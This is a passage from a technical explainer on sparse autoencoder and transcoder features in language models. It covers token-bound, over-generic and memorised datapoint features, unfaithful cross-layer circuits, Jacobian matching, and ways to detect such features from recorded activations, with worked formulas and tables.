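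Token information can also be hard to separate from a concept. In earlier experiments, Dooms and Wilhelm removed the token directions from the encoder's input. A feature for the Golden Gate Bridge normally fires on "Golden", "Gate" and "Bridge" in the right context. Without the token directions, it tended not to fire on those tokens, which made it harder to interpret.

Bricken and colleagues use the name "token-in-context" for features that fire on one token in one kind of text, such as their many features for "the". The predictions these features promote are evidence that the contexts matter. In the dictionary with 16,384 features, separate features for narrower subjects replace the general feature for "the" in mathematical prose. The one for machine learning promotes "dataset" and "classifier", the one for abstract algebra promotes "quotient" and "subgroup", and the one for gravitation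 promotes "gauge" and "Lagrangian".

Bricken and colleagues note that MLP layers are well suited to detecting combinations of tokens, which makes it more plausible that the model itself uses these combinations. They also suggest that people could understand such features as a grid of tokens and contexts, instead of interpreting a hundred features for "the" separately.

Other narrow features reflect the training text more closely. One fires mainly on "pone", an abbreviation for the journal PLOS ONE in citations, and predicts the full stop that follows. Bricken and colleagues found nearly the same feature in dictionaries for two separately trained models, with a correlation of 0.98 between their activations. Both models were trained on the Pile, a collection rich in scientific papers, where this feature fires on 0.02% of tokens. The feature is real and reproducible, but it captures a string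 that happens to be common in that collection.

### Stored words as a search vocabulary

Word-like features can be useful for finding documents. Retrieval models turn queries and documents into vectors so that a search engine can match them by meaning. *Latent Terms* (Clavié, Lee and colleagues, 2026) replaces the words in an ordinary keyword search with SAE features from such models.

The SAE has 32,768 features, 16 of them active on each token, and its training doesn't involve any search task. For each document, the method adds up each feature's activations over all the tokens and takes the square root. It then treats the result as a word count in BM25, a standard formula for keyword search. BM25 gives more weight to rare terms. If feature *j* fires in *n*ⱼ of *N* documents, its weight is

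$$\log\frac{N - n_j + 0.5}{n_j + 0.5}.$$

In a collection of a million documents, a feature that fires in ten of them has a weight of about 11.5, and one that fires in half of them has a weight of zero. The formula therefore automatically gives over-generic features little weight and narrow features the most.

Clavié and colleagues tested the method on 15 standard datasets, using a score on which 1 is a perfect ranking. It raised the average score of one retrieval model, Contriever, from 0.415 to 0.474, and that of another, Nomic, slightly, from 0.521 to 0.526. It lowered the average of a third model, which compares texts token by token, from 0.547 to 0.500. They also used LIMIT, a test that is easy for keyword search but very hard for models that use one vector per text. Contriever's own method found 2.7% of the relevant documents in its top 20 results. Contriever with SAE features found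 51%, and keyword search on the actual words found 95%.

A language model classified about a third of the features as lexical, such as one that fires on "bridge" regardless of context. Another 10% covered close paraphrases, such as "buy", "bought" and "purchase", and most of the rest covered broad topics such as archaeology. The search scores are for the whole vocabulary, so they don't show how much the lexical third contributes. The method did badly on BERT, a language model without retrieval training, scoring 0.245 against 0.419 for keyword search on the actual words. So the method seems to depend on what retrieval training adds to the activations, and its success may not carry over to features from ordinary language models.

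### Training features to persist

In *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025) propose a different change to training. Ordinary SAEs treat each token as a separate example, although the subject of a text usually stays the same from one token to the next while the words and grammar change. Bhalla et al. therefore reserve 20% of the features for high-level information and train these to reconstruct as much of each activation as they can alone. The full dictionary then fills in what is missing.

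A further term in the loss encourages the high-level features to respond similarly to neighbouring tokens. Let **z**ₜ be the list of high-level activation values at token *t*, and let *s* be cosine similarity. In one direction, the term for a token is

$$-\log\frac{\exp s(\mathbf{z}_t,\mathbf{z}_{t-1})}{\sum_j \exp s(\mathbf{z}_t,\mathbf{z}^{(j)}_{t-1})},$$

where *j* runs over the preceding tokens of all the examples in a training batch, most of them from other texts. With two examples, a similarity of 0.9 to the true neighbour and 0.1 to the other token gives a loss of 0.37. If the features always had the same values, both similarities would be 1 and the loss would be 0.69. The denominator therefore stops the SAE from achieving perfect consistency by learning features that never change.

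Bhalla and colleagues tested the result on Pythia 160M and Gemma 2 2B, using dictionaries of about 16,000 features. Simple classifiers identified an exam question's subject more accurately from these features than from those of two other kinds of SAE, and identified parts of speech about as accurately. Reconstruction quality was nearly the same. Steering with the high-level features produced more coherent text than steering with ordinary features, which often made the model repeat particular tokens when the steering was strong.

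Their smoothness results are more mixed on whether the features are less tied to single tokens. The score measures how sharply features change between neighbouring tokens, so lower is smoother. On Gemma, the high-level features scored 0.10 and the low-level features 0.15, compared with 0.15 and 0.12 for the corresponding parts of a Matryoshka SAE. The whole dictionary scored 0.13, the same as an ordinary SAE. Training seems to have moved token-bound features into the low-level group more than it removed them. This is still useful, because a researcher interested in meaning can look at the high-level fifth and ignore the rest. The standard test of feature labels didn't detect this difference, as all three kinds of SAE on Gemma averaged 0.83.

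Persistence can also make features too broad. In one variation, Bhalla and colleagues compared each token with a random earlier token from the same text rather than the previous one. Classifiers' scores for identifying which question a token came from rose by 0.11, but their scores for identifying its subject fell slightly. The features apparently encoded more information about which text a token came from than about what the text meant. When the researchers joined unrelated texts together, some features also kept firing after the subject had changed. They suggest that the model itself may retain the earlier context.

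Wang and colleagues included a temporal SAE in their comparison on Qwen3.5-9B. It was better than the ordinary SAE at matching two passages from the same document that had few words in common, placing the right passage in its top five 64.1% of the time. But its features still depended on particular words to detect backtracking, where a piece of reasoning abandons one plan and tries another. After the researchers removed cue words such as "wait", both the temporal and the ordinary SAE detected fewer than 5% of cases.

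Wang and colleagues had better results with SAEs trained on the average activation over a whole passage of 32 to 512 tokens. One version detected 66% of the backtracking cases, and 34.8% of its features passed their test for meaning, about twice the share for the ordinary SAE. They were testing their own method, so an independent check would be valuable. Averaging also discards information about individual tokens, so these features can help describe a passage but are less suited to explaining how the model chooses its next word.

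## Features that store data points the model did not memorise

Repetition can also lead a transcoder to look up a stored answer that the layer itself calculates. Olah treats this as a failure of mechanistic faithfulness, in which a replacement gives the right outputs through a different mechanism. Two sorting programs, for example, can return the same list by different steps. A transcoder's mechanism can differ only so much from the layer's, because it has to reproduce the layer's output after a single nonlinear step, but Olah's informal note gives a small example in which the two differ.

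### A layer that computes absolute values

The true layer in the example replaces each number in its input with its absolute value:

$$y_i = |x_i| = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_i) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_i),$$

where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. Two features per number, one for positive values and one for negative values, reproduce the layer exactly. In ordinary training inputs, each number is either zero or a random value between −1 and 1. On these inputs alone, Olah's transcoder learned almost exactly the expected features.

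He then made 5% of the inputs identical copies of **p** = [1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …]. The correct output for **p** is also **p**, and the layer has no special rule for it. The transcoder nevertheless learned a datapoint feature, which contributes

$$\mathbf{p}\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w\,\mathbf{p}\cdot\mathbf{x} - b)$$

to the output. This feature adds up the first three numbers, multiplies the sum by *w* and subtracts *b*. If the result is positive, it outputs that multiple of **p**. The table works through the case *w* = 1 and *b* = 2, leaving out the zeros after the third number.

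| Input | Sum | Datapoint feature's output | True output |
|---|---|---|---|
| [1, 0, 0] | 1 | [0, 0, 0] | [1, 0, 0] |
| [1, 1, 1] | 3 | [1, 1, 1] | [1, 1, 1] |
| [1, 1, 0.9] | 2.9 | [0.9, 0.9, 0.9] | [1, 1, 0.9] |
| [0.8, 0.8, 0.8] | 2.4 | [0.4, 0.4, 0.4] | [0.8, 0.8, 0.8] |

On [1, 0, 0], the datapoint feature is inactive and an ordinary feature gives the answer. On **p**, the datapoint feature alone gives the exact answer. On the last two inputs, it gives the wrong answer if the ordinary features are inactive, and the error grows quickly with distance from **p**.

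The ordinary features for these three numbers changed too, tilting so that they no longer fired on **p**. A feature for the first number could do this by computing ReLU(*x*₁ − ½*x*₂ − ½*x*₃), which gives 1 on [1, 0, 0] and 0 on **p**, but only 0.5 on [1, 1, 0], where it should give 1. Storing one example can therefore make the ordinary features less accurate on other inputs.

Training favours this solution despite these errors because the true solution needs three active features on **p** and the datapoint feature replaces them with one. Using two fewer features on 5% of inputs lowers the average by 0.1 active features per input. The datapoint feature's mistakes hardly affect the average error. If each number is nonzero in 10% of ordinary inputs, the datapoint feature fires on about one ordinary input in 48,000, so it fires on **p** about 2,500 times for every time it fires on anything else.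 The tilted features cause errors more often, since two or more of the three numbers are nonzero in about 3% of ordinary inputs. Olah describes memorisation at 5% repetition as marginal.

A transcoder benefits from memorising an example that the layer did not memorise only if the example recurs in its training data and its training includes a sparsity penalty. Without the penalty, using one feature instead of three has no benefit. When Olah varied the amount of repetition and the strength of the sparsity penalty, their product determined whether datapoint features appeared.

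No single passage makes up 5% of a normal text corpus, but a datapoint feature may replace more active features in a real transcoder. If it could replace 60, it would also save 0.1 active features per input on average when the passage made up only 0.17% of inputs. Nobody has shown that the threshold carries over this simply.

To detect memorisation, Olah takes a feature's contribution to the output on **p**, written **c** below, and calculates

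$$m = \mathrm{ReLU}\!\left(\mathbf{c}\cdot\frac{\mathbf{p}}{\|\mathbf{p}\|} - \max_{j \le 3} c_j\right).$$

The datapoint feature contributes [1, 1, 1], which gives √3 − 1, or about 0.73. An ordinary feature contributes something like [1, 0, 0], which gives 0.58 − 1 before the ReLU, so it scores zero. The total over all features measures how much the transcoder has memorised **p**. He calls the measure crude. It also requires knowing the repeated example and the correct features, which researchers don't know in advance for a language model.

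### When the stored example is correct

Suppose the real layer had a unit that detected **p** and output **p**, while its other units stayed inactive near **p**. The layer would then output [0.9, 0.9, 0.9] on [1, 1, 0.9]. The datapoint feature would describe this layer accurately, and the absolute-value features would be unfaithful to it.

In *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023) trained small networks on limited datasets. According to Anthropic's summary, networks that overfitted stored individual data points in superposition, while networks that generalised stored features. A comment on the forum post *Paper Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent* reports that data points and features appeared together in Adam Jermyn's extension, which used repeated data. The commenter also notes that a feature for a single data point is the sparsest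 feature possible, which makes memorised examples well suited to superposition.

Both kinds of layer output **p** when given **p**, so you can't tell from recorded copies of **p** which kind produced them. The layers differ only on inputs close to **p**, and a sample may contain almost none of these.

### Matching the layer's Jacobian

The Jacobian measures how a layer responds to very small changes around one input. It is a matrix whose entry in row *i* and column *j* gives the rate at which output *i* changes with input *j*. At **p**, the blocks for the first three numbers are

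$$J_{\text{layer}} = \begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0&1&0\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad J_{\text{datapoint}} = \begin{pmatrix}1&1&1\\1&1&1\\1&1&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

Raising the first input by 0.01 raises only the first output of the true layer, but all three outputs of the transcoder. The cosine similarity between the two blocks is 0.58, although the outputs at **p** are identical.

Olah therefore added the squared difference between the two Jacobians to the training loss, a method he calls Jacobian matching. Computing full Jacobians would be very expensive for a real layer, so he compares their effects on a random vector **v**, which gives the same penalty on average:

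$$\|J_{\text{layer}} - J_{\text{transcoder}}\|_F^2 \;\propto\; \mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{v}}\,\|J_{\text{layer}}\mathbf{v} - J_{\text{transcoder}}\mathbf{v}\|_2^2 .$$

For example, if **v** is [1, −1, 0], the true layer's output changes by [1, −1, 0] per unit, while the datapoint feature's output doesn't change. The penalty removed the datapoint feature in his example, though the ordinary features for **p** remained slightly tilted.

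The transcoder may be able to keep this penalty low without learning the right mechanism. A feature with large weights and a very negative bias can be barely active, which adds little to an L1 penalty, and still have a steep slope that corrects the Jacobian. Olah found that a sparsity penalty closer to counting active features helped considerably.

Matching the layer's Jacobian exactly may also be undesirable, because superposition adds components of little interest to it. If one property is active and the layer spreads it over ten neurons that also serve other properties, Olah expects the Jacobian to have one large component for that property and nine small ones for the others. A transcoder that matched all ten would reproduce the nine small ones too.

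### Jacobians of transcoders for language models

The Jacobians of real transcoders poorly match those of the layers they replace. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) measured a cosine similarity of about 0.3 on layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B. Nearly all of this came from features whose encoder and decoder directions closely matched a single MLP neuron. These features also reached about 0.3 on their own, while the rest of the dictionary reached only about 0.05.

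Some of the remaining features detect phrases. For each of 1,500 two-word phrases from web text, the researchers picked the transcoder feature that best detected it, and 75.6% of these features fired most strongly on their phrase. Almost none of the neurons that best detected the phrases did, although neuron activity still predicted the phrases with a mean AUC of 0.988. The layer may represent each phrase across many neurons, or the transcoder may have created a unit that the layer lacks. Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure how far the model itself represents these features.

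A low Jacobian score doesn't by itself indicate memorised examples. Lindsey, Chen and colleagues point out in *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms* that the rank of a transcoder's Jacobian can't exceed its L0. With 60 active features, the transcoder's output can respond to at most 60 independent directions of change in its input, while the layer may respond to many more. The researchers also found that wider transcoders tended to match the layer's Jacobian less well.

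Lindsey and colleagues' main example of an unfaithful description is arithmetic. Transcoders represented addition with separate features for facts such as "6 + 9 = 5 (mod 10)", meaning that the last digit is 5. A table of a hundred such facts could give the correct last digit for every ordered pair of final digits. But other work suggests that language models arrange numbers geometrically and add them with simple transformations, which the table leaves out. Lindsey and colleagues propose replacing individual features with larger, sparsely active linear transformations. In preliminary tests, these matched the layer's Jacobian substantially better at the same L0, though their roles were not always easy to interpret.

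Transcoders still do better than SAEs in some controlled tests. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) reports an average cosine similarity of 0.709 between a transcoder's output directions and the true ones in a test model, compared with 0.465 for an SAE's decoder. However, a direction with a similarity of 0.709 has only about half its squared length along the true one.

### Shortcuts across several layers

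A cross-layer transcoder can skip steps of a computation. Each of its features reads the activation at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. Researchers use these features to build attribution graphs, which trace how the features active on a prompt affect one another and the next token.

Using a cross-layer transcoder shortens the graphs. Anthropic's 2025 paper on circuit tracing, in the Transformer Circuits Thread, reports an average path from input to output of 2.3 steps with a cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with a separate transcoder for each layer. On a prompt about capital cities, the separate transcoders produced a chain of seven Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer transcoder reduced to features in layer 1. This shortening is convenient if every layer only strengthens the same signal, but the longer graph also showed Copenhagen and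 Denmark features reinforcing each other, and the shorter one did not. If this reinforcement also happens in the model, the shorter graph is unfaithful.

*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a paper at the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, shows the problem in a network with a known algorithm. The network takes four inputs, *a* to *d*, each 1 or −1, and checks whether both *a* differs from *b* and *c* differs from *d*. Its first layer compares each pair with neurons such as ReLU(*a* − *b* − 1). Its second layer adds the results, subtracts 1 and applies ReLU, so it outputs 1 only if both pairs differ.

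With enough pressure towards sparsity, a cross-layer transcoder trained on all 16 possible inputs reproduced both layers perfectly without ever activating a second-layer feature. Four of its first-layer features each activated on one of the four input combinations that should give 1, and wrote the final answer directly. Four others handled failed comparisons. Separate transcoders for the two layers also reproduced the outputs perfectly, but they kept the second step.

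Unlike Olah's datapoint feature, this lookup table makes no mistakes on the permitted inputs, because it has an entry for every case. But it misleads someone who wants to know how the network works or what would happen if part of it changed. Blocking the signal between the two layers destroys the real network's answer, whereas the transcoder's circuit doesn't depend on that signal.

The sparsity objective encourages this shortcut because an active first-layer feature can write to further layers with little or no extra penalty. TopK training counts the feature once however many layers it writes to. The usual penalty for JumpReLU cross-layer transcoders multiplies a feature's activation by the norm of its concatenated output vectors. At an activation of 1, a feature that writes a vector of length 1 to each of nine layers has a penalty of √9, or 3, while nine separate features would have a total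 penalty of 9. Adding up the lengths separately would remove this difference, but one practitioner who briefly tried it on Qwen 3 saw little change in how active features were distributed across layers.

The evidence from language models is less direct. In GPT-2 small, the first layer of a cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features as later layers. Separate transcoders trained together on the same data showed no such imbalance, so the activations alone don't explain it. In Gemma 2 2B, nearly all of the measured contribution to the top prediction came from features in the first two layers of a cross-layer transcoder. When separate transcoders were used, the contribution was spread fairly evenly across layers. The Gemma comparison used dictionaries from different sources, so differences in training may account for part of that gap.

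A newer transcoder for Qwen3-8B shows a milder imbalance. In *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) allowed 360 active features per token to be distributed freely over 36 layers. Layer 3 received 13.8 features, although early layers are easy to reconstruct, and the last layer received only 0.9. They consider the early surplus consistent with how little it takes to write to later layers. But layer 16, in the middle of the model, where reconstruction is hardest, received the most features, 14.4. Early layers therefore don't always do most of the reconstruction.

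In the ICML paper's most detailed case, Gemma 2 2B predicts "sell" after "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or" in the MIT software licence. With separate transcoders, two circuits seemed to combine, one promoting forms of "sell" and the other promoting present-tense verbs after a list of such verbs. The cross-layer transcoder had no features like the verb-list ones. Its graph led almost directly from early token features to the answer, as if the model had memorised the licence.

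The verb-list features also fired outside the licence, at the expected place in 11 of 20 new prompts with lists of present-tense verbs and in none of 20 control prompts. Steering against them changed the model's prediction from "sell" to "selling" on the real licence and had a similar effect on an invented one.

The researchers accept that they can't settle which graph is right, because nobody knows the model's true circuit. The model may use a shallow lookup for the licence, in which case the separate transcoders have added a step that the model doesn't perform. The steering results make this less likely, because the verb-list direction can change the verb's form even in the memorised text.

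## Detecting both kinds from recorded activations

A researcher can look for over-generic and lookup-table features without running the language model again, using only a record of which features were active on each token of a text sample and how strongly. The researcher estimates how often a feature fires, samples its firings at every strength, and counts the different tokens and contexts among them. They then remove duplicates, count again, and compare the dictionary's training text with text not used in training. These checks work better for over-generic features than for lookup-table features, because the record covers only the collected text.

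### Estimating density

If a feature fires on *m* of *n* tokens, its estimated density is *p* = *m*/*n*. If the tokens are independent, the standard error of this estimate is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

A feature that fires 200 times in a million tokens has a density of 0.0002, with a standard error of 0.000014, or 7% of the estimate. If it fires 320,000 times, the density is 0.32 and the standard error is 0.0005, or about 0.15% of the estimate.

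Tokens from the same document aren't independent, so the true error can be much larger. If the 200 firings came from ten documents with 20 firings each, another sample might contain seven such documents or thirteen, an error of about 30% of the estimate. Resampling whole documents instead of single tokens accounts for this. A feature that never fires in a million tokens may simply be rare, since at 95% confidence its density could be as high as three per million.

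Density also depends on the length of the pieces the text is split into. In Paulo and colleagues' test on web text, 15% of features never fired when the pieces were 256 tokens long, compared with 5% when they were 1,024 tokens long, the length used to train the dictionary. Densities are therefore comparable only if they come from similar text split into pieces of the same length.

### Sampling firings at every strength

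Some recent pipelines still label features from their strongest examples alone. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026), the labelling model is given the ten sentences on which a feature fires most strongly. If the feature fires 320,000 times, those ten sentences contain about 0.003% of its firings, all from the top of its activation range.

Top examples can make an over-generic feature look specific. Gao and colleagues examined the densest features in several dictionaries for GPT-2 small and repeatedly found one that fires on about 20% of tokens. Its strongest examples are mostly repetitive text, such as lists of dates, chapter numbers or chess moves, which suggests the label "repetition". But random samples of its firings usually looked unrelated. Another feature, active on about 30% of tokens, fires strongly on the first token of a text and much more weakly on later tokens, where its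 firings have no visible pattern. Gao and colleagues suspect that these weak firings are interference from the first-token direction.

To avoid this problem, the researcher can sort a feature's firings by strength, divide them into ten equal groups (deciles) and draw the same number of examples from each. Suppose only the strongest 5% of firings share a theme. The top ten examples would all fit the theme, but in a sample of 20 from each decile, only about 10 of the 200 would.

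An intruder test turns such a sample into a score without a label. In *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, a judge sees five excerpts, four of which activate a feature at similar strength, and tries to pick out the one that doesn't activate it. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time. The two researchers judged 56 features from a small language model and were right 65% of the time overall and 78% on the strongest activation deciles. An over-generic feature should score close to 20% on most deciles. A lookup-table feature should score well on all of them because its examples share the same wording, so a high score doesn't rule one out.

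In another version of the test, all five excerpts activate the feature, but one comes from a different decile. If a feature meant the same thing at every strength, the judge would have to guess and would be right 20% of the time. A language model judge picked out a weak example among the strongest ones 51% of the time, but a strong example among weak ones only about 13% of the time. Perhaps the weak examples were so varied that one of them usually looked more out of place than the strong one. These results rule out most features being simple on-off signals with one meaning.

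Discarding weak firings as noise may lose information. In *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability*, Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose (2025) trained dictionaries whose features can only be 0 or 1, so weak and strong firings look the same. The features became easier to interpret, but reconstruction got worse, and more features fired extremely often with no clear meaning. After an adjustment for how often features fire, ordinary dictionaries scored slightly higher on interpretability. The uninterpretable information seems to have moved to other features instead of disappearing.

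Examples from every decile are better for checking a label than for writing one. Paulo and colleagues found that labels written from them can be too broad to be meaningful. Some features also have no common theme in the text that activates them, at any strength, because their role is to influence the model's output. One feature in their study makes the model produce words about reputation, but the text on which it fires has no simple description.

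Lookup-table features present the opposite problem, because even a complete list of a feature's firings leaves out the inputs it misses. To find those, the researcher has to search the rest of the record for text that fits the label and check whether the feature fires on it. For a supposed fish feature, this means looking up sentences about fish that aren't among its examples. The search fails if the record contains no such sentences, so researchers also write new inputs. Tian and colleagues found eight features with interpretability scores above 0.9 that never fired on newly generated texts, though for three of them the way the texts began may have been the cause.

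### Counting tokens and contexts

A feature with 200 firings may have fired in 200 different situations, or 200 times on copies of one sentence. To measure this, let *p*꜀ be the share of a feature's firings that occur in context *c*. The effective number of contexts is the exponential of the entropy of these shares:

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \exp\Big(-\sum_c p_c \ln p_c\Big).$$

The result is *k* if the firings are spread evenly over *k* contexts, and close to 1 if nearly all of them come from one context. A context could be the last ten tokens, up to and including the one where the feature fires. A much shorter window would mostly count distinct tokens, while a very long one would make every context look unique.

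The table compares three hypothetical features on the same million tokens. Feature B fires 180 times on copies of one phrase and once in each of 20 other contexts.

| Feature | Firings | Density | Effective contexts | Firings without duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 320,000 | 0.32 | Up to 320,000 | Depends on the text |
| B | 200 | 0.0002 | 1.9 | 21 |
| C | 200 | 0.0002 | 200 | 200 |

For B, the phrase has a share of 0.9 and the other 20 contexts have 0.005 each. The entropy is therefore 0.095 + 0.530 = 0.625, and e to the power of 0.625 is about 1.9. B and C have the same density, so density can't distinguish them. Removing duplicates cuts B's firings by almost 90% and leaves C's unchanged.

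The 20 other contexts matter most for deciding what B is. If they express the same idea as the phrase in different words, B may represent a concept that happens to occur mostly in boilerplate. If they are misspelled or shortened copies of the phrase, B is probably a lookup-table feature. Exact matching treats these copies as different contexts, so it's better to merge contexts that share most of their tokens.

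A high effective number of contexts doesn't make C a concept feature. That number can't exceed the number of firings, so a fair comparison of A with C uses 200 random firings of A, which would probably also come from about 200 contexts. C might fire on the same word in 200 different sentences. Applying the same formula to tokens would reveal this, because C would have one effective token and 200 effective contexts.

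Gao and colleagues used a token version of the formula that weights each token by the feature's average squared activation on it. In GPT-2 small, about a quarter of the features formed a group with fewer than 100 effective tokens each, while some of the others had up to 1,000. For a newer dictionary design, *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports a median token entropy of 7.8 to 8.0 bits among features with no close match in a standard dictionary, or about 220 to 256 effective tokens (2 raised to the entropy). The typical feature in this group is therefore not tied to a single word, but it could still be over-generic.

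A simpler measure is the share of a feature's total activation that comes from its top 30 tokens. The mean of this share can mislead when a few features are strongly token-bound. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* reports a mean of 0.40 but a median of 0.27 for one set of candidate reasoning features from Gemma 3 4B, so a strongly token-bound minority raises the mean.

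Researchers still have to read the tokens, because a feature for a string such as "pr", which occurs inside many tokens, can have a high token count although the tokens have nothing else in common. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 dictionaries on the same GPT-2 layer, changing only the random seed, and compared features that reappeared in nearly every dictionary with features that reappeared in almost none. Both groups included features with low and high token entropy. The word "substring" appeared in the labels of 38.9% of the features that rarely reappeared, compared with 11.3% of those that usually did. Features that usually reappeared could be tied to wording too, since "phrase" appeared in 32.0% of their labels, compared with 4.1% for the others.

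### Training text and held-out text

A feature that stores passages from the dictionary's training text should fire less often on held-out text from the same source. If the two samples are the same size and firings are independent, the difference between the two counts has a standard error of about the square root of their sum. If a feature fires 200 times on training text and 150 times on held-out text, the difference is 50 and the standard error is about 19, so the drop is probably real.

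Feature B might show no drop, because boilerplate that is common in the training text is usually common in held-out text from the same source. The researcher should remove any held-out passages that also occur in the training text. B would then fire about 20 times, while C's count should hardly change unless C also depends on repeated passages.

Firing counts can also change because the two texts cover different subjects. In Paulo and colleagues' dictionary of 131,000 features, 30% fired no more than 200 times in ten million tokens of web text, compared with 15% on text closer to the dictionary's training data. In a dictionary of 16,000 features for the same model, only about 10% fired fewer than 200 times on the web text. Paulo and colleagues take this as a sign that the wider dictionary learned more features specific to its dataset. Such features don't necessarily store passages. A feature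 for programming, for example, would also fire less on text with little code.

The choice of text can change the label too. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes a study of the language model BERT in which people gave the same directions very different meanings depending on which dataset the top examples came from. Using several sources therefore helps, but keeping only features that fire in all of them would bias a search for lookup-table features by removing those that store text found in only one source. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* uses this filter in one experiment to compare four text collections fairly.

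### Rare and dense features in a radiology model

Density alone isn't enough to classify a feature, because a feature that rarely fires can still be interpretable. In *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders*, Bouzid, Bannur and colleagues (2025) studied MAIRA-2, a model that writes reports on chest X-rays. They recorded 16,384 features at 500,000 token positions, had GPT-4o label them, and measured how well each label predicted firing. One of the most interpretable features fired at only 159 positions, or 0.03%. Its label was "Elevation of the hemidiaphragm" (one half of the diaphragm sits too high), and its detection F1 score was 0.97.

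The two densest features that Bouzid and colleagues describe had worse labels. One fired at 99.3% of positions and scored 0.40, and the other fired at 86.8% and scored 0.67. But a feature for reports that don't compare the image with earlier ones fired at about 20% of positions and scored 0.79. In one test, strengthening this feature made the model leave such comparisons out of its report. Across the whole dictionary, they saw no correlation between density and F1.

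Density was more informative in Boltz-1, a model that predicts the structure of proteins and other molecules. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that almost no features in a high-frequency band were clearly interpretable. Even where density is linked to interpretability, it can't identify the kind of feature. *ContextBench* (2025) sorts features by density and diversity separately. Its hypothetical low-density features include a detector for semicolons and a cue for Danish, and its high-density ones include a detector for the word "I" and a cue for mathematical text.

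The radiology feature's score of 0.97 is also weaker evidence of a concept than it seems. Bouzid and colleagues tested labels on the strongest fifth of firings, which is only about 32 of this feature's 159. They compared these with random positions where the feature did not fire. Few of those positions would mention the diaphragm, so the test included few near misses.

Another feature with almost the same label fired at 14,739 positions, 93 times as many. The rare feature may fire on only one way of describing the finding, or it may represent the finding well but fire on one token in each report, while the common feature fires on many. Reading the reports in which only the common feature fires would help distinguish these possibilities.

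### Fitting word patterns

If a feature stores phrases, a short list of word patterns should predict when it fires. Gao and colleagues tested this with an improved version of Neuron to Graph (N2G). The method takes up to 16 texts that activate a feature and finds the shortest ending of each on which the feature still fires at no less than half its original strength. It then replaces each remaining token with a blank to test whether that token matters. If a feature fires on "as soon as" and still fires when a blank replaces "soon", the pattern becomes "as * as", where the asterisk matches any token. Adding a blank at the start tests whether the feature depends on its position in the text.

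The patterns then serve as a label whose precision and sensitivity can be measured. Sensitivity is measured on up to 16 further firings, and precision on other text that matches the patterns. The patterns had a precision of 0.97 and a sensitivity of 0.56 for one GPT-2 feature, but 0.06 and 0.05 for another.

High precision and sensitivity suggest a token feature or a stored list of phrases. Low values mean only that no short pattern fits, so the feature could represent a concept with many wordings or be over-generic. An over-generic feature can still score high if it is very dense. If a feature fires on 90% of tokens, a pattern that matches every token has a precision of 0.9 and a sensitivity of 1. Precision is therefore informative only when compared with the feature's density.

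N2G needs more than the recorded activations, because it reruns the model on shortened texts. A rough substitute is to take the last few tokens before each firing, find the same string elsewhere in the record, and count how often the feature also fires there.

### Maps of shared features

The checks so far examine one feature at a time. A code-correlation map shows how the whole dictionary groups inputs. Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Projecting Assumptions*, take inputs from known categories and compare their lists of activation values, or codes, using cosine similarity. For two inputs with codes **z**ₐ and **z**ᵦ, the similarity is

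$$\frac{\mathbf{z}_a\cdot\mathbf{z}_b}{\|\mathbf{z}_a\|\,\|\mathbf{z}_b\|}.$$

They arrange the results in a grid, with inputs from the same category next to each other. If the features match the categories, the grid has bright blocks along its diagonal and is dark elsewhere.

Suppose the inputs are two legal texts and a recipe, and every active feature has a value of 1. If one feature fires on all three texts and each text also has one feature of its own, every pair has a similarity of 0.5, so the legal texts are no more similar to each other than to the recipe. The shared feature makes texts from different categories similar, and the separate features add no similarity between the legal texts. If a shared law feature replaces the legal texts' separate features, their similarity to each other rises to 1, while their similarity to the recipe stays at 0.5. A researcher can find which features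 cause an unexpected bright area by calculating how much each one adds to the numerator of the similarity formula.

Hindupur and colleagues first tried this on artificial data with known groups. With ReLU and JumpReLU autoencoders, inputs from three different groups had similar codes, and a clustering algorithm merged the groups. They also compared features by how strongly each fired on every input. In a vision model, images from different classes had dissimilar codes, but features associated with different classes still fired together in all the dictionaries.

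Such overlap can be legitimate. A feature for the background of a picture should fire on pictures of both churches and dogs. Hindupur and colleagues designed their tests for categories that exclude one another, and note that overlapping concepts may produce different patterns. Their autoencoder, SpaDE, separated the artificial groups best but divided one in two. They warn that too much sparsity could produce features for "special cases rather than generalizable concepts". On a map, this would look like several small bright blocks where the researcher expected one.

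### Signs, innocent explanations and further checks

| Sign in the record | Innocent explanation | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| Density above 0.1 | The feature tracks position or part of speech, or is half of an antipodal pair | Compare its values with those properties, and look for a feature with the opposite direction |
| Strong examples share a theme but weak ones don't | The weak firings are interference and add little to the reconstruction | Measure how much of the total squared activation comes from each decile |
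| No theme at any strength | The feature concerns the output, or depends on text outside the excerpt | List the tokens it promotes, and read longer excerpts |
| One effective token but many contexts | The model needs to track that token, or the feature responds to it only in certain contexts | Find uses of the token on which the feature is silent, and present the token to the model alone |
| Many firings but few effective contexts | A concept happens to occur mostly in one repeated passage | Remove near-duplicates and read what remains |
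| Fewer firings on held-out text | The subjects or excerpt lengths differ | Match both, remove shared passages and count again |
| Short word patterns predict the firings | The concept nearly always has the same wording | Write inputs that keep the meaning but change the words |
| Inputs from one category share few features | The category combines several different concepts | Divide the category and draw the map again |

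## Testing features on newly written inputs

In recorded text, a feature for the word "watermelon" and a feature for the fruit fire in almost the same places. Newly written inputs can distinguish the two. They can also reveal where a feature fails to fire when it should, or fires when it shouldn't.

| New input | Example | Feature for the fruit | Feature for the word | Over-generic feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
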